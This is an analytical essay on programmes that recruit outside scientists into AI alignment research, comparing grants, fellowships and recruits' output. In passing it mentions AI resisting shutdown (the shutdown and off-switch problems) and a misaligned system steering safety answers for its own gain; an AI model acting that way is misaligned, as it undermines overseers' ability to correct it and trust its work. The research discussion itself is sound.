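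By early 2017 the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per grant, and recipients had organised or attended 87 workshops. These counts don't show whether the grants led to new research, because a relabelled project would add to both totals. Open Philanthropy also looked at about eight projects that had been below the cut-off before it added its money. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, but this compares the projects with their own plans and doesn't show what the researchers would have done otherwise.

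As with Tegmark's students, the best comparison would be with the applicants who narrowly missed out. The institute ranked the finalists, so it may still have the data for this. Only the institute or someone it trusts could do the study, because the names of the rejected applicants are confidential.

### Philosophers at the Center for AI Safety

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, asked a dozen academic philosophers to take a longer break from their everyday work and hosted them for seven months. They were asked to clarify ideas that technical researchers used loosely, such as what it means for an AI system to have a goal or accept correction.

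Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and some competition prizes. The grant therefore provided at most about $119,000 per philosopher, including the centre's own costs. This is close to the median project grant of 2015, but it covered seven months instead of up to three years, so it could pay for much more of the recipient's time each month.

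Few of the fellows seem to have been senior. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of their drafts, says the programme supported doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and professors. According to a post by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, he was an assistant professor and his frequent co-author Simon Goldstein was an associate professor. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, described himself as a postdoctoral fellow in Munich. The fellowship is therefore better evidence about moving into alignment from a distant discipline than about moving late in a career.

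The philosophers produced work quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists 18 original papers, or one and a half per fellow, and a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. In the earliest draft listed, dated 20 February 2023, Elliott Thornley disputed a common argument that any sufficiently capable agent must act as though it were maximising a single score. By October he had a draft with three theorems on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of designing a useful AI that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. That problem is closely related to the one in Russell's off-switch game. Goldstein also worked on it, by considering an AI whose goal is to be shut down.

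Philosophers can start quickly because they need no laboratory and their usual method, examining arguments closely, applies directly to a field full of informal ones. A philosopher can begin by finding a gap in somebody's reasoning, whereas Daniel Murfet needed years to apply his geometry to neural networks. But this speed is limited evidence of influence, because a philosopher may finish a draft correcting an argument in weeks, and it takes much longer to see whether the draft changes what technical researchers do.

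Relabelling existing work as AI safety research was less of a danger here than in 2015. The fellows worked among people who studied AI safety, on problems the programme had chosen, and heard guest speakers from DeepMind and university AI groups. Continuing unrelated work for seven months in that setting would have been awkward. Some fellows did choose subjects near their previous ones, but such work could still be about AI, as when a philosopher of ethics asks whether a rule-following AI would be safe.

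The more likely failure is that people leave the field afterwards. The centre's last dated news item is from October 2023, and Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the fellowship among its past projects. There seems to be no published account of which fellows were still working on alignment two years later. Papers from late 2023 don't show who stayed, because journals and conferences often publish work long after its author has moved on. Some fellows organised workshops and won $50,000 to bring technical and philosophical researchers together, which is encouraging because people who planned to leave would have had less reason to do so.

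### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, where Geoffrey Irving works, has a much larger programme called the Alignment Project, which began in 2025 and made its first awards in February 2026. The institute says the first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects. The average is about £450,000 (some $600,000), roughly four times the average project grant in 2015, before adjusting for inflation.

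The UK government's *The Alignment Project* offers between £50,000 and £1 million for most projects, and more in some cases, along with computing power and advice from alignment experts. The larger grants can pay for several people, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the 2015 grants. The programme is open to many disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science, and the first awards went to researchers in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

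The money comes from governments, charities and companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas from outside the leading companies. Aaronson's unused watermark lends some support to this argument. Researchers who depend on a company's money may also hesitate to criticise it, but having many funders reduces that pressure.

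Recipients can keep their university posts and other projects, so joining the programme requires less of a change than the philosophy fellowship did. This makes it easier to attract senior scientists, who often won't give up a laboratory. It also makes relabelling possible again, on a larger scale. An expert in cryptography or game theory could obtain £450,000 for a problem in their own field by adding an opening paragraph about AI. Advisers who know alignment well may catch this when general reviewers would not, especially if they talk to recipients both before and during the project.

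Some of the Canadian awards are much smaller, at $165,000 for one year. They could pay for a postdoctoral researcher or let a professor try out a problem, as Aaronson's first year at OpenAI did. They are too short to support a doctoral student, and studies of grant length suggest that riskier research takes more than a year to show benefits. Their value will depend largely on whether successful projects receive longer grants.

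### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder that also supports the Alignment Project, took a narrower approach with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which started from one design. Researchers would write a mathematical model of an AI system's setting, such as an electricity grid, and state precisely what must not go wrong. The system would then have to supply a proof, or at least a bound on the risk, before anyone let it act.

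This gives mathematicians a much clearer job than a general invitation to work on alignment. A logician can improve the language for writing such models, and an expert in verification can make the proofs easier to check. Neither first has to decide what the field's important problems are, whereas Tsimerman's institute still has to find the questions it will work on.

The drawback is that everyone's work depends on the same plan. If researchers can't model a complicated setting well enough, even a perfect proof about the model will be weak evidence of what the AI does in reality. The tools might still be valuable for ordinary software or pure mathematics, but they would contribute little to alignment.

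Relabelling could take an unusual form in this programme. Without misleading anyone, a mathematician may do exactly what the funder asked and produce a fine general theory of modelling that nobody ever connects to an AI system. The programme can catch this by requiring the groups to combine their tools at some stage and use them to check a working system, even a simple one.

### What the programmes asked for

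| Programme | Typical funding | What recipients had to do | Most likely hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $130,000 for up to three years | Run a project on robust or beneficial AI beside their other work | Old research under a new title |
| Philosophy fellowship, 2023 | At most about $119,000 for seven months | Spend the period on problems in AI safety | Return to old subjects afterwards |
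| Alignment Project, from 2025 | About £450,000 | Run an alignment project, usually from their existing post | Old research under a new title |
| Canadian awards | $165,000 for one year | Run a short alignment project | Stopping before the work matures |
| Safeguarded AI, from 2024 | Shares of £59 million | Build part of a design the funder chose | Tools that nobody applies to AI |

None of these programmes required an established professor to leave a permanent job for alignment. The philosophy fellowship came closest to a full-time move, and it mostly attracted people earlier in their careers. Funders who demand more will recruit fewer senior scientists, but a programme that demands little will attract some who don't intend to change their work.

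Asking applicants what they will do if they don't get the money would help a little, though they can guess which answer the funder wants. What they do after the money runs out is harder to disguise. A researcher who only relabelled old work has no reason to keep the label, so alignment should disappear from their papers within a few years unless another funder pays for it. The Alignment Project plans a second round, and the institute could record now what each applicant was working on, including those it turns down. It would then be easy to check the same people's papers in 2028 and 2031, which would provide the comparison that nobody made for the researchers funded in 2015.

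## Testing the explanations against the cases

The table codes the eight main recruits on the five conditions and on research yield. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who moved before either was a professor, are in the last row for comparison.

| Scientist | Published on AI before | Students | Three years ahead | Institutional home | Under 50 | Research yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
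| Max Tegmark | No | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| Daniel Murfet | No? | Unknown | Yes? | No? | Unknown | Yes |
| Boaz Barak | Yes? | No? | Unknown | Yes | No? | Yes |
| Scott Aaronson | No | No | No | Yes? | Yes | No? |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Too early |
| Jacob Tsimerman | No | No | Unknown | Yes? | Yes | Too early |
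| *Shai and Riechers* | No | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes? | Yes? |

The entries describe each scientist's circumstances at the start of the move, because success brings students and money later. Aaronson therefore counts as having no students, although he now has a group in Texas. "Students" means students or postdoctoral researchers shared the alignment work. "Three years ahead" means the scientist had a grant or permanent post that allowed at least three years on alignment, and did not plan to leave the subject sooner. "Institutional home" means an employer was paying specifically for alignment work.

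Yield is "yes" if people outside the scientist's circle have built on the alignment results, if a company uses the method, or if several people the scientist trained have stayed in the field. A question mark means the public evidence suggests an answer but doesn't settle it. Of the 48 entries for the eight main recruits, 17 have a question mark or are unknown.

Some of these entries are debatable. Tegmark and Murfet have "No?" for an institutional home because their universities employed them as a physicist and a mathematician, though both found collaborators there and were free to change subject. Aaronson has "No?" for yield because his watermark does little to make a model behave as its developers intend. Bengio's safety bound dates from July 2026, so researchers outside his group have had little time to use it.

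### The five conditions

A condition isn't necessary for producing research if a productive recruit lacked it, and it isn't sufficient if an unproductive recruit had it. Four of the eight recruits count as productive (Russell, Tegmark, Murfet and Barak) and two as unproductive (Hinton and Aaronson, though Aaronson's classification is doubtful).

Earlier work on AI was neither necessary nor sufficient for producing alignment research. Tegmark and Murfet produced it without that background, while Hinton had more of that background than almost anyone alive and did not. This doesn't contradict the pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured, which is an average over millions of papers and allows many exceptions. Having a method that already fits a question about AI explains the cases slightly better. Russell and Murfet had one at the start and Aaronson did not. But Tegmark didn't have one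 either, and he was productive partly because people like Gurnee and Marks brought the tools.

An institutional home also fails both tests if the doubtful entries are right. Tegmark and Murfet began without one, and Aaronson had at least a partial one at OpenAI. It seems to affect what kind of research recruits can do more than whether they do any. Barak could not have retrained OpenAI's models while working only at Harvard, but Murfet needed little from an employer to write his first papers on neural networks.

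No age cutoff separates the recruits who produced research from those who did not, because Aaronson was younger than all the productive recruits whose ages are known and Hinton was older than all of them.

Having students and time explains the cases better. Neither Aaronson nor Hinton had students working on alignment at the start or three years set aside for it. Barak probably had no students working on deliberative alignment, which suggests that students aren't necessary, but he had 14 co-authors. If we widen the condition to having other people who did much of the daily work, all four productive recruits in the table meet it and neither of the unproductive ones does.

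That match is less impressive than it looks. There are 15 ways to choose four people out of six, so an irrelevant condition that happened to hold for four of these six would match the results one time in 15. With six such conditions to try (the original five and the widened one), the chance that at least one would match by luck is

1 − (14/15)⁶ ≈ 34%,

if the conditions are independent. The true chance is probably higher, because the widened condition was chosen after the results were known.

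The pattern also depends heavily on Aaronson. If the watermark counts as alignment research, he was a productive recruit with neither students nor three years, and both conditions fail. The only unproductive recruit left would be Hinton, who did not try to do research. So the eight include no clear case of a senior scientist who set out to do alignment research, had several years to do it, and produced nothing. Such people probably exist, and some may be among the professors who received grants in 2015, but their later work is hard to classify.

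### Conditions that occur together

The effects of students and time can't be separated with these cases. Five of the eight have a known entry in both columns, and the two entries agree in all five. Russell, Tegmark and Bengio had both students and time, while Aaronson and Hinton had neither. This is unsurprising, since a professor who plans to leave a subject after a year can't take on doctoral students in it.

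Two facts are missing: whether Barak joined OpenAI without a fixed end date, and whether Murfet worked mainly with other established mathematicians. If both are true, both men were productive with time but without students. Time would then look more important than students, though on the evidence of only two people.

The column for time records intentions as well as money. Aaronson and Tegmark both had permanent posts, at Texas and MIT, but Aaronson meant to go back to quantum computing after a year. Five years of funding in 2022 would have changed his entry in the table, but not necessarily his plans. Hinton lacked four of the five conditions and had also decided to stop doing research, so we can't tell from his row which of these mattered.

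### Understanding the problem

Perhaps none of the five conditions matters much, and recruits differ mainly in whether they understand what needs solving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put this view most strongly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. One of the items is that nobody can pay brilliant people from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. Nine months later, Colbourn proposed paying that amount.

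Yudkowsky argues that someone who has done great work in a field with quick feedback may not do it in alignment. A mathematician usually learns of a mistake when a colleague reads the proof, and an engineer learns of one when the bridge sags, so people can recognise a genius in such fields. In alignment, a method may work on every system weak enough to test safely and then fail on the first one strong enough to be dangerous.

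Yudkowsky adds that these people chose fields where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed them elsewhere. He also argues that whatever quality alignment requires is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it. In his view, newcomers would not know where the real difficulties are and could not tell good work from bad. The funders could not tell either unless he checked everything himself, which he said he lacked the stamina to do.

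He conceded that very talented people who are interested for their own reasons and have done the reading have a better chance than a random person, especially if they are still in their twenties. He preferred to spend the money differently, by credibly promising to pay a lot for good work after someone had done it, and keeping this separate from bets on people who might do it.

Paying afterwards only helps if somebody can recognise good work. Suppose one recruit in 20 would produce it. Paying all 20 in advance at $5 million each costs $100 million for one success. A $50 million prize costs half as much if the judges are always right. But if they also accept one bad entry in ten, they will award an average of 1.9 undeserved prizes as well as the deserved one, which brings the average total to $145 million. The prize is cheaper only if the judges accept fewer than about 5% of the bad entries.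 Yudkowsky thinks the field has no reliable way to tell real progress from noise, so his own proposal has the same problem as Colbourn's.

Aaronson's first leave fits the argument fairly well, since he arrived without a project and his best-known work addressed none of the problems he had listed. Tsimerman may face something similar.

Russell fits this explanation less well. He saw for himself the danger of giving machines the wrong goals, and his off-switch game addresses one of the problems on Yudkowsky's list, how to build an agent that lets people shut it down. Yudkowsky says MIRI tried to find a coherent formula for such an agent and failed. He would presumably answer that Russell hasn't solved the problem either, because the machine's deference doesn't last.

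That answer may be right, but it makes the argument useless for explaining why some recruits did better than others. By Yudkowsky's standard, hardly anyone inside or outside the field has made real progress. He also wrote that reading his list could not turn anyone into a core researcher, because such a person could have written it unprompted. If only he can apply the test, nobody else can check whether Russell passes and Aaronson fails.

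Others doubt that long experience of alignment gives people such good judgement. In the discussion of *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on the field by alignment researcher Richard Ngo, Wei Dai pointed out that around 2013 MIRI itself planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include a single philosopher. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theory and MIRI never got far enough to build anything dangerous. Still, if the people who understood the problem best could stick with that plan for years, a newcomer's misjudgements are weaker evidence that outsiders in particular lack understanding.

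Yudkowsky allows that outside talent could help in principle. Near the end of the list he imagines worlds that survive, where half of the people who would have gone into string theory go into alignment instead and make real progress. Those physicists would be entering a field that a whole generation had taken seriously, with many colleagues able to criticise their work. The cases can't show whether outsiders would make progress under those conditions, because no such field existed when Russell or Tegmark moved.

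### Ability and technical knowledge

John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in alignment lack the skill to make progress on its hardest problems. He thinks they need roughly the general technical skill of a physics postdoc, and that a doctorate in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning, does not provide it. He does not think the physics degree itself is necessary, and has only an undergraduate degree himself.

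Wentworth's explanation is about how the field finds people. He says that in the years before 2024, many came through effective altruism clubs at universities, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering students. When these students see no way to begin on a hard problem, he says, they turn to an easier one, whereas physicists tend to see somewhere to start once they understand the problem. In the comments, he explained that he valued physicists less for raw intelligence than for the many tools of applied mathematics they know. Someone who knows more of these tools is more likely to notice that a problem in AI resembles a solved problem elsewhere.

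Riechers and Murfet are good examples, because each brought a mathematical tool that few people in machine learning could have applied.

All eight main recruits are above Wentworth's bar, however, so ability at that level can't explain the differences between them, just as height explains little about which professional basketball players score most, because all of them are tall. Testing Wentworth's claim would require a comparison with people below the bar who tried the same problems. Tegmark, the only physicist among the eight, provides weaker evidence for the claim than one might expect, because the work that made his group prominent in alignment depended on Gurnee and Marks, who came from other subjects and had learned interpretability within the existing field.

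LessWrong members later reviewed the post in the forum's look back at 2024. One reviewer scored it −4, judging it unhelpful overall, and wrote that Wentworth was wrong about things anyone could check, such as the technical background of people in MATS. The reviewer thought most of the post expressed one person's taste for physics-like research, and that recruiting cleverer people was not an interesting solution. Another scored it +4 and agreed that recruitment through student clubs was a problem, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and taste, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

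A commenter who had recruited for the field in France argued from experience against selecting for intelligence. The commenter had organised a symposium for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective universities. The people who succeeded in alignment in the long run were those who were already motivated, had read the field's main texts and were willing to publish their thoughts online, rather than the top students. The commenter admitted that the students may have been too young for a fair comparison with physicists. There are no published figures, and people who had read the main texts may also have found it easier to get jobs from others who had.

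Wentworth also wanted the new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would not pick up its habits. The cases are evidence against this. Aaronson's students in Austin have benefited from working with Christiano's centre in Berkeley, and Tegmark's students from Neel Nanda. Shai, whose work Wentworth would presumably admire, said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show its faults by doing better work. He warned them against settling into the role of outsiders with interesting ideas and no results.

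### Choosing problems that yield papers

The recruits who produced research may simply have chosen easier problems. Wentworth illustrates this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone could tamper with the sensors people use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate between AI systems and gets small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth calls this searching under the streetlight, after the joke about a drunk who looks for lost keys where the light is good.

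Renewing funding only for people who produce results can shift a field heavily toward easy problems. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. In two years, 2% of the first group and 60% of the second produce a result, and funders renew only those who did. The field then has 62 people, and 60 of them, or 97%, work on the easy problem. This would be true even if a result on the hard problem were worth a thousand times as much. Judging the groups by their number of results would favor the easy problem, even though the group on the hard one did more good if each of its results was worth more than 30 of the others.

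Funders are one cause in Wentworth's account, but he thinks individual researchers also flinch from hard problems, often within seconds, and justify doing so afterwards. They may say that the simpler version is a useful step, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

The French recruiter thought that Aaronson had worked at OpenAI on a problem that suited techniques he already knew. The dates support this criticism up to a point, since the watermark came quickly and the harder questions stayed open. But it is unfair to say that he avoided the harder questions, because he kept working on them.

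Teams could also make fast, measurable progress on Barak's deliberative alignment and on Marks and Tegmark's search for a representation of truth in Llama 2. Russell, by contrast, spent nine years on assistance games before they worked at a useful scale, and Bengio has chosen a design that may take even longer. Both had the security to wait. Time may therefore help mainly by letting people choose slower problems. If so, counting results after three years would miss the benefit.

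The reviewer who scored the post −4 defended choosing tractable work, arguing that a researcher has one career and can reasonably prefer a modest problem with a good chance of success to a vital one with almost none. In the calculation above, the easy problem is the better choice if a result on the hard problem is worth fewer than 30 results on the easy one. Nobody knows how many it is actually worth, and Wentworth and the reviewer disagree mainly about this. The reviewer also repeated the researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway, so alignment need not be unusual.

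It is also hard to tell in advance which tractable problems will lead to important results. In the same discussion, a commenter recalled that many academics had paid little attention to early large language models, which looked like an amusement but led to something much bigger. Interpretability could also become important, or it could prove a dead end. Wentworth agreed that it might be on track to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. He thus made a partial exception for interpretability, where Tegmark and Murfet did most of their work.

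A company can reinforce the preference for easy problems. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety plan. Two respected thinkers disagree about the danger, and the executive adopts the view that is easier to reconcile with racing. Ngo makes a historical version of this argument in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), arguing that research done in the name of alignment helped the three leading companies build more capable AI, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning.

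If Ngo is right, a company's use of a method is poor evidence that the method contributed to alignment, and Barak's "yes" in the table becomes doubtful, since deliberative alignment also made OpenAI's models better products. In the discussion of Ngo's first post, one reader suggested that progress on capabilities was much easier than progress on alignment, which would explain the imbalance without implying that anyone had chosen badly. Another reader defended Anthropic's safety work and thought a rival in its place would have done less.

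In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, including in how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But he thought the improvement had not kept up with the higher stakes, and that problems such as resistance to deliberate attacks were still not fully solved. On this view, a recruit can help make models measurably better aligned while the overall danger grows.

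### Conviction

People who came to alignment with a question of their own may last longer than people who were invited, mainly because early work in the field gets little outside encouragement. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that the scarce quality was a willingness to stay confused for years without publishable results, and cited Einstein, who took about ten years to get from the first hint of special relativity to the theory. Someone who took up a problem because a funder asked has less reason to tolerate years of confusion. Yudkowsky goes further and says he has little hope of getting real alignment work from anyone who needed someone else's argument to notice the problem.

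Russell and Tegmark both fit this explanation. They were worried about AI before the funding arrived and are still working on the subject ten years later.

Aaronson is the best case against Yudkowsky's version. He had known the arguments for years and moved into alignment only when other people asked him to, yet he went on to start his own research group. His conviction seems to have come after he began the work, so a funder who required prior conviction would have rejected him in 2022.

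Hinton's case shows that conviction about the danger is not enough to produce research. He was convinced enough to give up his job to warn people, but he had no research question he wanted to pursue. Murfet's case is almost the reverse, since his 2020 work on singular learning theory was about the statistics of neural networks, and an alignment organisation formed around it only later. Curiosity about a particular question may therefore matter more than alarm about AI, as the second reviewer of Wentworth's post suggested. Aaronson had likewise told his readers that he wanted a technical question more than money.

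Conviction is also easy to find in hindsight. People who stay in a field for ten years look determined, and nobody interviews those who were just as determined and got nowhere. A reader objected to the example of Einstein on these grounds, noting that plenty of people are obsessed with the wrong thing. A better measure of conviction would be what a scientist had written about alignment before anyone offered money. Tsimerman would do well on this measure because in 2025, the year before he joined OpenAI, he co-wrote a paper on human extinction from AI. His institute's visitors will have come in response to an invitation, so comparing them with him in a few years could help show whether early conviction matters.

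### Timing

Until the 2020s, alignment researchers had little to experiment on. The networks available in 2016 could recognise pictures and play games, but they could not hold a conversation, follow a written rule or try to deceive anyone. Outsiders could examine the inner workings of capable language models only when companies began releasing the models for download. Recruits who arrived earlier may have been slow to produce results because they were waiting for something to study.

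Tegmark's record fits this explanation well, since he stayed a professor at the same university but published far more once such models existed. Barak could not have developed deliberative alignment in 2018, whatever his talent or funding, because the kind of model it requires did not yet exist.

But other recruits produced their main results without capable models. Russell and his colleagues wrote the theory of the off-switch in 2016 with pencil-and-paper mathematics. Aaronson's watermark needs only a list of probabilities for the next word, and he worked it out before ChatGPT was released. Both he and Hinton moved into alignment when many models were available to study. Timing therefore explains when experimental work became possible better than it explains who did it.

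Recruits who moved earlier have also had longer to produce something that others use. Russell and Tegmark moved in 2016 and have had ten years, while Murfet has had six, Aaronson four and Hinton three. Among the recruits with a verdict, all who moved before 2022 are productive, but Barak is the only later one who clearly is. A table drawn up in 2018 would have shown hardly any alignment research by Tegmark, so Aaronson's present entry may be due as much to how recently he moved as to students or funding.

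A related argument is that theorists arrived in a field that advances by experiment. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that almost all progress in deep learning had come from trial and error, often through crude tricks, rather than from sophisticated theory. The post predicted that alignment would progress the same way, and therefore expressed scepticism about Paul Christiano's attempt to solve the problem with advanced mathematics.

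Barak and Aaronson fit this expectation. Both were theorists, but only Barak turned to experiments, and he produced a method that OpenAI uses. Likewise, few people found assistance games convincing until Laidlaw and colleagues made them work in Minecraft. But those researchers used theory to decide what to build, and Shai and Riechers used it to work out what pattern to look for before they trained a network.

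Readers of Ngo's first post argued about whether the theory can ever be good enough. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory of it would need absurdly simple assumptions. Ngo replied that before Newton nobody would have expected so much of the physical world to follow from a law as short as *F* = *ma*, and that a subject often looks messy only because people don't yet understand it. Another reader added that only a few people had seriously tried to find such theories, while a huge effort had gone into improving neural networks. But someone who had contributed a main result to this kind of theory said that its main attraction was that it was fun, and that it had little to do with the AI systems companies are building now.

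This disagreement matters more for future recruits than for past ones. If Ngo is right, a theorist's work may prove very valuable, but only after a long time, and few of the eight have had long enough. If his critics are right, mathematicians who want to help should expect to spend much of their time running experiments.

### When AI can prove the theorems

Recruiting mathematicians made most sense when only mathematicians could prove difficult theorems. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists acknowledged in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI systems can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics, but they objected to how AI companies pursue such problems. They think a famous problem is valuable mainly because people gain new ideas while solving it, and that a stream of answers nobody has fully understood could harm the subject. They believe AI's ideas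 would never be fully realised without mathematicians willing to develop them and fit them into what is already known.

Tsimerman, who was not among the 25 initial signatories, has drawn more drastic conclusions. He no longer takes graduate students because he expects AI to overtake mathematicians soon. Yet he is inviting mathematics professors to work on AI safety, and by his forecast the first of them will have less than two years before AI overtakes them too.

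The two decisions are consistent if the visitors are there to do more than prove theorems. Somebody still has to decide what a safe system is and which assumptions about it are believable. An AI system could check the proof of Bengio's safety bound, and might well have found it, but even a perfect proof wouldn't show that the bound's assumption about training is true. An AI system could also help investigate that assumption, but people would have more reason to check its work there than in pure mathematics. A misaligned system might gain from a particular answer, and a proof checker can't detect whether a definition of safety leaves out something people care about.

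Quick proofs could also help mathematicians find out which definitions are useful. A mathematician who can test ten definitions in a week, by asking an AI system what follows from each, gets something closer to the fast feedback that Yudkowsky said alignment lacked. The feedback would only be about the mathematics, and a definition with elegant consequences may still describe no real AI system.

If AI systems can do the work that theorists used to give their students, a recruit will also need fewer people. Having others to do the daily work was the only condition that matched the table exactly, though that may not mean much. Tsimerman has no students, but he may need them less than Russell and Tegmark did in 2016.
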